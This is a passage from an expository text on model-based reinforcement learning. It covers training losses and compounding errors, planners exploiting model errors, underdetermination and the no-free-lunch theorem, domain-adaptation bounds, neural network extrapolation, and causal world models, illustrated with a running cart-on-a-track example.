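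### The dispute over the training loss

*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) disputes the common view among practitioners that compounding errors explain the failures of model-based agents. One of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) in the simulation lemma is the size of the largest possible value. Relative to that scale, the error grows only in proportion to the horizon, which Jiang calls the best one can hope for from single-step data. When many methods that learn values without a model are used for planning, their error grows faster with the horizon. This suggests that chaining predictions is not the only cause of model-based agents' failures.

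Jiang explains that common training losses do not make the lemma's error small. That error is the *total-variation error*, which is half the L1 error between the predicted and true probabilities. Theorists keep it small by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that gives the recorded next states the highest probability. Deep-learning practitioners more often train a network to output one next state and minimise its squared distance from the recorded one. In the cart's world, a predicted speed of 0.501 m/s instead of 0.500 has a squared error of one millionth. Its L1 error is 2, the largest possible, because the two distributions put all their probability on different states. With an error this large, even the tight bound permits a misjudgement of 99 points out of 100.

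A model like this can still be good enough if the value function is smooth, because a predicted state close to the true one then has nearly the right value. Jiang's example is linear control with a quadratic cost, where the value function is smooth and squared error is the right loss. The value function is not smooth for the cart that receives a reward of 1 for standing at a chosen mark. If the model predicts a stop exactly at the mark and the cart stops 1 cm beyond it, the predicted value is 100 and the true value is 0. If the reward fell off gradually with distance, the same miss would be almost harmless.

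Jiang also cites Talvitie's 2017 finding that models of raw pixels easily produce "illegal" images, which the real system could never show. The next prediction then starts from an input unlike anything in the training data. A model with a small total-variation error would instead generate mostly observations that the real system could produce.

Lambert and colleagues find that errors explode in unstable systems. In such a system, states that start close together soon have very different futures, so the value function is unlikely to be smooth, which removes the justification for squared error. This finding conflicts less with Jiang's view than it seems to. Jiang is right that repeated prediction need not be ruinous, but with the losses in common use, whether it is ruinous depends on how sensitive the system is and cannot be determined from a low squared error on single steps.

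Changing what the model predicts does not automatically help. Some latent models have to predict their own next code. In a random environment, a high loss can mean either that the model is bad or that the code accurately represents something unpredictable. Training therefore favours codes that leave out whatever is hard to predict. MuZero, a program that DeepMind introduced for board games and Atari, instead learns a model by predicting the rewards along a sequence of actions. Jiang gives a two-step example in which a wrong model has a lower loss of this kind than the true one. The first step leads at random to state A, where going left earns 1 and going right earns 0, or to state C, where the rewards are reversed. A false model that always predicts a state B, with a reward of ½ either way, has an expected squared error of ¼. The true model predicts A or C at random, so it is wrong half the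 time and its expected squared error is ½. Under the false model, the best policy has a value of ½, although an agent that observes its state can earn 1 every time.

### Short rollouts and multi-step models

The most common remedy is to keep the model's rollouts short. The agent adds up the predicted rewards for H steps and uses the critic's estimate of the rewards after that. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that most methods keep rollouts to between 1 and 20 steps. This limits the model's error but leaves the agent dependent on the critic, whose error is weighted by γ^H. For γ = 0.99, that weight is 95 per cent after 5 steps, 82 per cent after 20 and 13 per cent after 200.

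A fixed rollout length is also a poor fit for a model whose accuracy varies between states. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) therefore let the length depend on the state. They treated the model's one-step error as a reward and learned its expected sum over the coming steps using standard value-learning methods. The agent then averaged value estimates from rollouts of different lengths, giving less weight to lengths with a high expected error. They tested this in a maze of four rooms, with a model that was perfect in three rooms and entirely wrong in the fourth. Learning with a fixed length diverged, while the adaptive version learned faster than a model-free method. The approach needs recorded transitions from a room to measure the model's error there, so it does not help with rooms the agent has never entered.

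Later work found that short rollouts can lead to large value overestimates even if the model is perfect. When an agent learns from a fixed data set, some states appear only at the end of short rollouts. The critic supplies values for these states, but training never corrects those values. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes this as the "edge-of-reach" problem. Its method uses long rollouts, so that discounting reduces the weight of the critic's values. It stops each rollout when an estimate of the model's uncertainty passes a threshold, so the safety of the long rollouts depends on that estimate.

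Another remedy avoids feeding predictions back into the model. Asadi and colleagues trained a separate function for each horizon h to predict the state after h actions directly from the starting state. The intermediate predictions are used only to choose the next action. In their bound for a one-step model, an early error counts once for every later step it affects, so the weights on the errors add up to 28 for a horizon of 8. In the bound for the multi-step model, each of the 7 errors counts once. This helps only if predicting h steps ahead is not much harder than predicting one. In an unstable system it is much harder, because the h-step function is very sensitive to its input.

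On three standard control tasks with horizons of up to 8 steps, averaged over 100 runs, the multi-step model always matched or beat the one-step model. It required training eight functions, but the total running time less than doubled. The horizons were short, however, and the simulated environments were small. An alternative from the same period needs less computation. It trains a one-step model on its own predictions, so that the model learns to recover from slightly wrong inputs. Training with rollouts of several steps, which improved the recent robot models, follows a similar idea.

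### Why planners find the errors

Even a model with no tendency to overestimate will make a planner too optimistic. Suppose that 100 plans have the same true value and that the model scores each with independent, normally distributed noise of variance 1. Each score is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, and that score exceeds the true value by about 2.5 on average. The excess is about 1.5 with 10 plans and 3.9 with 10,000. If one of the 100 plans is better than the rest by 1, the planner will pick it only about 8 per cent of the time.

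This selection effect is the simplest form of *model exploitation*, in which a planner chooses actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. The term does not imply intent. Searching the same flawed model more thoroughly mostly turns up more errors that make plans look better than they are, although it also finds more good plans.

Errors are also larger where data are scarce, which biases the planner towards unfamiliar plans. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for 50 familiar plans and 1 for 50 unfamiliar ones, again with equal true values. The best-looking familiar plan is overrated by about 0.2 and the best-looking unfamiliar one by about 2.2, so the planner almost always picks an unfamiliar plan. Real model errors are neither independent nor normally distributed. Plans that pass through the same states share errors, and if the model overrates a whole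 region, a planner can keep returning to it.

In one of Jiang's counterexamples, an agent goes left or right 30 times, and only the last move affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. A false model agrees with this except that it predicts a reward of 100 for going right all 30 times. A random behaviour policy makes that sequence about once in a billion runs. If training checks only the rewards, a million recorded runs would therefore almost certainly contain no evidence against the false model. A planner that searches the model for the best sequence will go right every time and earn 0. Training on the states would expose the error quickly, because the false model has to track the past moves and so predicts states that never occur.

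To measure how far a new policy departs from the data, theorists use a *coverage ratio*. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that policy π spends at a state-action pair in the true environment, and d^D(s, a) the pair's share of the data. The ratio is

C(π) = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a).

Moving from the data to the new policy multiplies the weight of any pair by at most C. If a pair makes up 0.1 per cent of the data and the new policy spends 20 per cent of its time there, C is at least 200. The average model error therefore also rises by a factor of at most C. With C = 100, an average error of 0.0001 on the data can become 0.01 under the new policy. The simulation lemma still holds if e is replaced by the average L1 error along the policy's own path, so this is enough to permit the 49.5 points calculated above.

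If a policy leaves the support of the data, as a plan that sends the cart past the 6-metre mark does, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The true visits d^π are usually unknown before the policy has run, but Jiang notes that the lemma can also be reversed, so that the ratio uses the policy's visits inside the learned model. A designer can estimate those from rollouts. If the path predicted by the model stays where the model is accurate, the real path will stay close to it. When the ratio is high, a designer can collect new data with the new policy. Where that is too dangerous or expensive, the agent can instead assign lower values to plans whose consequences the model predicts less reliably, a rule called pessimism.

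In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) describe an early experiment in which an agent exploited a learned model. The task came from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The training data came from 10,000 runs of a random policy. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network learned to predict these numbers for the next frame and whether the player would die. An evolutionary search then trained a small controller entirely inside this model, which they call a dream.

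In the first trials, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving the right way. These movements do not work in the real game, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes this as winning the modelled version of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller also received the recurrent network's internal memory as an input, which made it easier to find movements that disturbed the predictions.

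Their remedy was to make the dream more random. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance enters each predicted frame.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained in the two least random dreams did no better than chance. The top row is not a clear case of exploitation, because at a temperature of 0.10 the modelled monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Every policy therefore looked nearly perfect, and the search had no basis for choosing between them. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because the controller had to find the particular movements that triggered the error.

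More randomness made such tricks unreliable, and at a temperature of 1.15 the game inside the model was harder than the real one. At 1.30 the average score in the real game was lower, though still far above chance. Scores also varied much less between runs, which Ha and Schmidhuber describe as a less risky strategy. They treat the temperature as a setting to be tuned, but tuning it on scores inside the model would have led to 0.10, the worst choice in the table. Only tests in the real game showed that 1.15 was better.

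## Why can data not settle what happens outside the training regime?

Ha and Schmidhuber could find out where their model was wrong by playing the real game. A designer who has only recorded data cannot check predictions outside the training regime this way, however large the record is. The argument for this has three premises.

1. Many models make the same predictions throughout the support of the data.
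2. These models make different predictions outside it.
3. A test on data from the training regime compares only predictions inside the support.

Choosing between such models therefore requires an assumption about how the unrecorded part of the world resembles the recorded part. Philosophers call this situation *underdetermination*.

The one-floor cart model, fitted to the first 6 m of track, applies v′ = 0.5v + u everywhere. A two-floor model that switches to v′ = 0.9v + u at the 8 m mark fits every recorded transition just as well, and a million more transitions from the same 6 m would not distinguish the two. But the two-floor model predicts that a cart will coast five times as far past the mark.

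Infinitely many other models fit just as well. The floor could change at any point beyond 6 m, and from there the speed could shrink by any factor k between 0 and 1. A cart that crosses that point at 1 m/s then coasts 1/(1 − k) metres, which can be any distance above 1 m.

Predictions outside the data can still be right, as the one-floor model's predictions are at 7 m. If the designer knows that the whole floor is uniform, the data are even enough to determine the friction everywhere, but that knowledge has to come from a source other than the data.

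### Hume and Goodman

David Hume gave the argument its classic form in 1739. Inferences from observed to unobserved cases depend on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume argued that pure reasoning can't justify this principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and that experience can't either, because any argument from past experience to future cases already relies on it. He concluded that people make such inferences out of habit, though he thought this instinct might serve them better than reasoning would.

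Past extrapolation supports the one-floor model only if we assume that extrapolations that worked before will keep working. A rule fitted to the first 3 m of track also held for the next 3 m, but it stops working at the 8-metre mark, within the following 3 m.

In 1954 Nelson Goodman raised a further difficulty. Even if past patterns continue, there are always several to choose from. Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain time t, or if it is blue and not observed before t. Until t, every emerald examined is both green and grue. Emeralds first examined after t will be green if the first pattern continues and blue if the second does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox shows that learning by induction requires distinguishing predicates that can be projected onto new cases from those that cannot.

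The grue puzzle can be adapted to the cart's floor. A stretch of floor is "droil" if it lies before the 8-metre mark and is dry, or lies beyond the mark and is oily. Every recorded stretch is both dry and droil, but on this track only the droil pattern continues past the mark. "Droil" seems artificial because its definition mentions the mark. However, in a language whose basic words are "droil" and its opposite, "oidry" (oily before the mark, dry beyond it), the definition of "dry" has to mention the mark, because dry floor is droil before it and oidry beyond it. Which pattern looks simpler depends on the vocabulary, and for a learned model the designer's choice of inputs and network components plays that role.

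### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, makes this point by counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with small tables of possible worlds. We can do the same for the cart's track by dividing its first 10 m into ten stretches, each dry or oily. The record shows that the first six are dry, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible floors for the other four. A learner that predicts "dry" for all four makes no errors on one of these floors, one error on four, two on six, three on four and four on one. Every other learner, including one that predicts "oily" for all four, has the same distribution of errors. Averaged over the 16 floors, each learner gets half the unseen stretches wrong.

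The general theorem concerns m possible inputs, each with one of two labels. A learning situation D is a probability distribution over inputs and labels, S is a sample of n < m examples from D, and A(S) is the classifier that algorithm A produces from S. L is the share of errors on inputs that do not occur in S. If U is the uniform distribution over all learning situations, then for every algorithm A

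E[L(A(S))] = ½, with D drawn from U and S drawn from D.

Wolpert's original version allows any distribution of inputs and averages uniformly only over the ways in which labels can depend on them.

The result also depends on counting each prediction as either right or wrong. Environment models usually train on squared error, and some algorithms do better than others on that measure even under a uniform average. If the next speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a learner that always predicts 0.5 has an average squared error of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for one that always predicts 0. The first learner does better because 0.5 is the middle of the range, and it has learned nothing from the data.

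The theorem also applies to testing on held-out data. In cross-validation, a designer tries several algorithms on data held back from training and keeps the one with the lowest error. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, considers a scientist who keeps the one with the highest error instead. Averaged uniformly over all possible worlds, the two procedures have the same error on unseen inputs. Wolpert stresses that the uniform distribution is a mathematical tool, not a belief about the world. He uses it to show that an algorithm's success depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is applied to. If two universes have produced the same data so far, scientists cannot use those data to find out which one they are in.

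Critics have pointed out that the uniform average assumes the conclusion. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described the uniform distribution as a random universe in which learning is impossible. In that universe, the next stretch is as likely to be oily as dry even after a thousand dry ones, so all learners are equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find that Wolpert gives no good reason to take this universe as the standard.

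Sterkenburg and Grünwald replace the theorem with a weaker statement that needs no averaging. For any algorithm that is a fixed function of the data, there is a situation in which it does badly while another algorithm does well. A learner that always extends the recorded floor fails on the oily track, where a learner that always expects oil after 8 m succeeds. On a track without oil, the results are reversed. This weaker statement is enough for the underdetermination argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also conclude that many standard algorithms take a class of models as an input alongside the data. Theory can show that these algorithms use the data well relative to that class, but this does not establish that the class suits the world.

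### The domain-adaptation bound

The no-free-lunch theorem assumes no connection between the examples a learner has seen and those it will meet. In practice a designer often has some information about the new conditions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier that learns from labelled examples of a *source* distribution and then has to work on a different *target* distribution. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the shares of source and target inputs that a classifier h gets wrong. For every h in a class H,

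ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

Two classifiers in H can disagree at different rates on source inputs and target inputs. The divergence d is twice the largest such difference in rates over all pairs in H. The last term, λ, is the combined error ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*) of the best single classifier h\* for both distributions.

On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where h and h\* disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these errors gives the bound.

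A designer can measure ε_S(h) on labelled source data. Estimating d requires target inputs but no labels, because d depends on where classifiers disagree, not on which is right. One way to estimate it is to train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, since a low error means a large divergence. But λ includes the target error of h\*, which can't be measured without target labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) therefore calls this term "nonestimable".

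Suppose the classifier predicts whether a coasting cart on the track loses more than 30 per cent of its speed in one step. The right answer is yes on dry floor and no on oil. The source inputs are positions from 0 to 6 m, where the floor is dry, and the target inputs are positions from 8 to 14 m, where it is covered in oil. Suppose also that H contains only two rules, "always yes" and "always no". The two rules disagree at every position, so their rate of disagreement is the same on both stretches and d is zero. The source error of "always yes" is also zero, so both quantities the designer can measure are zero. But λ is 1, because each rule is right on one stretch and wrong on the other. On a track without oil, the measurements would be the same but λ would be 0.

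Now let H contain every rule of the form "yes up to position c, no beyond it". The rule with c = 8 is right everywhere, so λ is 0. But the rules with c = 8 and c = 14 disagree everywhere on the target stretch and nowhere on the source, so ½d is 1. There is still no guarantee, but the designer can now see this from the positions alone, because the richer class has moved the uncertainty from the unmeasurable λ to ½d, which can be measured. This does not establish how well a model can detect such a shift in practice.

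Some methods try to reduce the divergence by learning a representation in which source and target inputs look alike. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that this cannot supply label information missing from the source data. If no single classifier works for both distributions, making the inputs look similar does not help.

An upper bound does not show whether a better learner could do without these terms. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that it could not. Their learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. It can also rely on *covariate shift*, the common assumption that the right label for any given input is the same in both distributions. The cart satisfies this assumption because the friction at each position never changes. Even under covariate shift, a small divergence alone is not enough,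 and neither is a small λ alone. In both cases, for every learner and any number of examples, there is a target labelling on which the learner has an error of at least ½ with a probability of at least ½.

The proof uses two possible targets with the same inputs and opposite labels. The source data are the same for both, so they give the learner no information about which target it faces. The errors of any classifier it produces add up to 1 across the two targets. No input occurs in both source and target, so both cases trivially satisfy the covariate shift assumption. To make the divergence small, the proof takes the odd multiples of a tiny step as source inputs and the even multiples as target inputs. Simple classifiers can barely separate the two sets, yet every target label may differ from the source labels on either side of it.

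The same paper examines the popular remedy of giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the target inputs. With the same training data, this remedy reduces the target error from 1 to 0 in one example and raises it from 0 to 1 in another.

The earlier bound guarantees a low target error when the divergence and λ are both small. Without target labels, a designer has to assume that λ is small.

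### Does a preference for simple models help?

The main reply to these results is that the real world is full of regularities, unlike a random draw from all possible worlds, and that simple models have a good record of predicting it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, defend this view with algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that encodes it. They argue for a universal bias towards simplicity that would let a learner succeed in all interesting domains, and they describe a classification algorithm that does well on structured problems under what they consider reasonable assumptions. Wolpert counters that a preference for short programs is itself a prior, so success under that prior is consistent with his theorem.

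The reply does undermine the claim that all learners are equally good in the actual world. But it does not remove the need for an assumption, because "the unrecorded part of the world is as simple as the recorded part" is an assumption too. Bayes' rule shows where it enters. For two models M₁ and M₂,

P(M₁ | data) / P(M₂ | data) = [P(data | M₁) / P(data | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)].

If both models fit the record equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and seeing the data does not change the odds. In the current edition of the encyclopedia entry on induction, Henderson suggests that the prior may be exactly where empirical assumptions enter inductive inferences.

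On the cart's track, the simpler model is wrong. Suppose every number in a model takes 10 bits to write down and each extra bit halves the prior probability. The two-floor model needs two more numbers than the one-floor model, a second friction factor and the position of the change. The odds are therefore 2²⁰, about a million to one, in favour of the false model. Data from the first 6 m will never change these odds, but one recorded step on the oil would rule out the one-floor model.

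However, about a million two-floor models have the same first friction factor, one for each combination of second factor and position. If the track is 20 m long, 70 per cent of them place the change beyond 6 m and fit the record. If the prior otherwise treats both kinds of model alike, those that fit have a combined weight 0.7 times that of the one-floor model. A learner that keeps every model that fits will therefore give a probability of about 41 per cent to a change somewhere ahead, while one that keeps only the simplest model will give it none. The 41 per cent depends on the prior as much as the million-to-one odds do, but it is a far better guide to how little the record settles.

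Philosophers have tried to defend extrapolation in a similar way. Henderson describes the view that a regularity needs to be explained by an underlying law, and the objection that a law restricted to the observed region might explain it just as well. John Foster replied in 2004 that a law restricted to a particular period is more mysterious than one that holds at all times. Applied to places, the same preference would select the one-floor model. The true law is universal, since friction depends on the surface and only the surface changes, but the record contains no oily surface, so the friction on oil remains unknown. More specific assumptions, about causes or about components that recur in new combinations, may do better than a general preference for simplicity.

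### How neural networks extrapolate

Designers of neural networks rarely write down a prior. The architecture and the training method favour some functions over others, and this inductive bias determines what the network predicts outside its data.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied ordinary feedforward networks with *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is built from linear pieces, so it has to become linear far enough from the data. Xu and colleagues proved that for a two-layer network, in the idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps, the slope along any line out from the origin approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. In experiments with real networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became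 almost straight just outside the training range, and linear fits to them always had an R² above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect line.

The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. This matters, for example, when air resistance grows with the square of the speed. Suppose a network learns y = v² accurately up to v = 10 and then continues with the slope it has reached, 20. At v = 20 it predicts 300, but the true value is 400.

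A ReLU network can extrapolate a linear function correctly if the training data cover every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues proved this for the same idealised networks as the data grow. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input was constant or when some inputs had only one sign. Missing combinations of inputs also violate the condition, as with the pusher who always held the cart at constant speed.

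The cart meets the condition if the designer measures position from the middle of the recorded stretch and collects more varied data, with speeds and pushes in both directions. According to the theorem, the network's predictions then converge to the one-floor model, v′ = 0.5v + u, at every position on the track. More data from the dry floor only bring the network closer to this model.

Other architectures extrapolate differently. Networks built from tanh, an S-shaped function, extrapolated tanh well when the training range was wide enough, but not other functions. Networks with squaring units could extrapolate a quadratic with two layers but not with four, because extra layers produce higher powers. *Graph neural networks*, which combine information from connected nodes, worked on some harder problems, including shortest paths and the motion of bodies under mutual forces. To find a shortest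 path, an algorithm repeatedly adds distances and takes the minimum. If the designer builds the minimum into the network, the part left to learn is linear, and the network can handle larger graphs than it trained on. Xu and colleagues conclude that success requires building the task's non-linear steps into the architecture or the inputs, which takes knowledge of the task or a long search for a design that works.

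Later work found that transformers, the architecture behind language models, generalise more broadly when their training tasks are varied enough. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers on linear functions. Given several examples of an unfamiliar function in its input, the network had to predict the function's value at a new point without any change to its weights. The training functions pointed in a limited range of directions, measured by an angle that reaches 180° when every direction is included. Transformers trained on a range below about 120° did well on new functions from that range but failed outside it. Above about 120°, they did well in all directions, including those absent from training. Testing only within the training range would not have revealed the failures of the narrowly trained networks.

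*Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) found something similar with ciphers that replace each letter with another. A transformer trained only on English text could also decode random strings of letters, with accuracy close to that of known attacks. It needed more examples for random strings than for English. This may be because it had also learned to use regularities of English that random strings lack.

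These transformers generalised to new tasks, but they received examples from each new task in their input. A cart model of this kind might adapt after a few steps on the oil. Before the first step, though, its input would contain only data from dry floor, so its prediction for the oil would depend on its inductive bias.

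## What would generalisation beyond the training regime require?

The assumptions that could justify a prediction outside the training regime differ in strength. Strong assumptions need little new data but do more damage when false.

### Known physical structure

A designer who knows the form of a physical law only has to measure its constants. A ReLU network extends the air resistance curve as a straight line beyond its data. If the designer instead writes y = cv² into the model, where y is air resistance and v is speed, one noise-free measurement gives c = 1, and the predictions are correct at higher speeds too.

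The law must also hold in the new region with the same constants. The rule v′ = kv + u has the right form everywhere on the cart's track, but the friction factor k is 0.5 on dry floor and 0.9 on oil. The rule alone therefore does not determine the cart's speed on oil. However, only the value of k is missing, and it could be calculated from a single step on the oil.

A *symmetry* is a transformation g that can be applied before or after a step with the same result. If f gives the next state from state s and action a, then f(gs, ga) = g f(s, a). The cart's speed has a mirror symmetry on either surface, since reversing the speed and the push reverses the next speed. A model with this symmetry built in can learn leftward motion from rightward runs alone. Similarly, a model with rotational symmetry built in can predict a drone's eastward flights from northward flights alone, if there is no wind.

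Building in a symmetry that the environment lacks can make a model predict wrongly. On a uniform floor, the cart moves the same way wherever it is on the track, so a model with shift symmetry can apply data from the first 6 m at any position. On this track, the same model will predict the wrong speed on the oil. Training it on data from the oil will not correct the error, because the model cannot represent friction that varies with position. A designer who is unsure of a symmetry can instead penalise violations of it during training, since contrary data can outweigh a penalty.

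*Conserved quantities* restrict a model in another way. The energy of a frictionless pendulum stays constant, but an ordinary network makes a small energy error at every step, so its predicted swing may slowly grow or die out. A *Hamiltonian network* instead learns an energy function H(q, p) of position q and momentum p, and derives the motion from it:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

By the chain rule, dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0. The predicted motion therefore conserves H whatever the network's weights are, apart from errors in the numerical integration. But H is learned, and a network trained on small swings may conserve the wrong quantity in large ones. The assumption that energy is conserved is also false for any system with friction, so a model built on it would predict that the coasting cart rolls for ever.

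Conservation laws often leave several outcomes open. If a 1 kg cart moving at 1 m/s hits a stationary 3 kg cart, conservation of momentum requires v₁ + 3v₂ = 1, where v₁ and v₂ are the light and heavy carts' final velocities in m/s. If the carts stick together, both move on at 0.25 m/s. If the collision loses no kinetic energy, the light cart bounces back at 0.5 m/s and the heavy one moves forward at 0.5 m/s. To choose between these outcomes, a designer needs to know how the materials behave.

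### Causal structure

Knowing which variables influence which helps even without a complete law. A *causal Bayesian network* represents these influences as a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. An *intervention* changes a variable from outside, replacing its conditional probabilities and leaving those of the other variables unchanged.

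Suppose the cart has a camera that detects whether the floor shines, and the record now covers both surfaces. Every oily stretch shines and no dry stretch does, so a model can predict friction perfectly from the shine. If someone polishes a dry stretch, this model will wrongly predict that it is slippery. A causal graph with an arrow from oil to shine gives the right answer, because polishing changes the shine but not the oil. But a graph with the arrow reversed fits the record equally well. Pushing the cart across a polished dry stretch would show which graph is right, whereas more recordings of untouched floor would not.

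An agent's own actions can serve as interventions too. If the pusher chooses each push at random, the push does not depend on the cart's speed, so its effect is clear in the data. The pusher who always held the cart at constant speed provided no such evidence.

Causal structure also limits how much a model has to relearn, because a shift that alters one mechanism leaves the others valid. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) shows that, among models of one cause and one effect, the causal model adapts faster by a large factor when the intervention is on the cause.

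### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent needs causal knowledge to generalise across a sufficiently wide range of shifts, and that no other inductive bias can replace it.

The agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. Its *regret* δ is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best policy. A *local intervention* applies a function to one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value, shifting it by a constant or flipping it from true to false. A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions, chosen at random with given probabilities.

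The theorems connect regret with the accuracy of a causal model in both directions:

- If the agent is optimal under all mixtures of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that affect the utility.
- If its regret is at most a small δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model, whose error grows at most linearly with δ. Weak causal links may be missing.
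- If a causal model's probabilities are accurate to within a small ε, the model is sufficient to find policies whose regret grows linearly with ε.

The first two results hold for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent bets on whether a stretch of floor is oily and earns 1 if it is right. Oil occurs naturally with unknown probability q. An experimenter leaves the floor alone with probability p and pours oil on it otherwise, so the chance of oil is pq + (1 − p). An optimal agent changes its bet when this chance equals ½, which gives q = 1 − 1/(2p). If the agent changes its bet at p = 0.714, then q is 0.3. An agent with regret of up to 0.05 might change its bet anywhere between p = 0.68 and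 p = 0.75, so its behaviour only narrows q to between about 0.26 and 0.33. Interventions on the shine would reveal the direction of the arrow in the same way.

The result requires the agent's regret to stay low under every mixture of local interventions on all the environment's variables, including any that it cannot observe. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned a less complete causal model. The agent also receives a description of each shift, which makes its task easier. When shifts are unannounced, it therefore needs at least the same knowledge, and even with a good causal model it must also find out which shift has occurred.

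The theorems also require that the agent's decision not change the environment variables that affect the utility, which is a more serious restriction for environment models. They cover a bet on the floor but not a push that moves the cart. Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to such tasks. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper whose title indicates that it makes this extension.

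The theorems establish what a robust agent needs, but they do not show that training will provide it. If the data do not determine the causal structure, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts. Richens and Everitt point out that even perfect knowledge of how two variables vary together is generally not enough to determine the direction of causation. Unlabelled inputs from the new conditions can in principle help to determine that direction.

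*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* considers an agent that doesn't know which shift has occurred. The agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the current state and the possible shifts, and uses it to plan. Over a finite number of steps, the value function remains piecewise linear and convex in these probabilities, as in ordinary planning with hidden states, so planners can use the same family of methods. The agent must still start with a causal model and a set of possible shifts.

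### Adding a causal layer to a latent model

In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried to give existing latent models a causal structure. They added a layer that connects the latent variables through directed links, and penalised any cycle of links during training. To test a model, they changed one variable in a simulator, such as an object's position, and computed the true next observation. They then measured how often the model ranked this observation first among several candidates.

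Across eight base models and four simulated domains, the layer raised this score in 21 of 32 cases. The largest gains were in the simulation of three bodies that attract each other by gravity, where two models' scores rose from about 11 to 41 per cent. In simulated chemistry, however, one model's score fell from 53 to 36 per cent. Another model's accuracy on ordinary one-step predictions fell from 99.5 to 16 per cent.

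The causal links may not explain most of the gains. In another test on the gravity task, the base model scored 11.5 per cent and the full method 31 per cent, but the same training without the causal layer reached 27.7 per cent. The method also used the simulator's true state during training to give the latent variables a fixed meaning. Without it, accuracy on ordinary predictions fell from 91 to 9 per cent. Recorded video usually lacks this information, so these results are weak evidence that a causal layer would help a model of the real world.

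### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for sequential environments, where each action affects what comes next. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that the agent observes the state fully. The transition probabilities must never change, and every state must be reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the 3-metre mark, then push left", or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem also assumes that, for every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

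An algorithm can then recover a model of the environment from the agent's policy alone. For n > 1, its estimate P̂ of each transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] ).

The algorithm gives the agent either-or goals and records its choices. For example, the agent may have to repeat a push 50 times and commit at the start to one of two outcomes, at most k slips of the wheel or more than k. A competent agent changes its choice when k passes the expected number of slips, so the point at which it switches reveals the probability of a slip. This explains why the bound resembles the error of a frequency estimated from n trials.

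For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the bound is 0.10 if the agent is optimal and 0.14 if δ is 0.5. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent must therefore still have learned a fairly accurate model, provided that it can pursue long goals. The cart's wheel jams with a probability of 0.005 per push. For a transition this rare, the bound for an optimal agent is 0.014, almost three times the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned it. The theorem doesn't cover a permanent jam, because the cart can't return to its earlier states.

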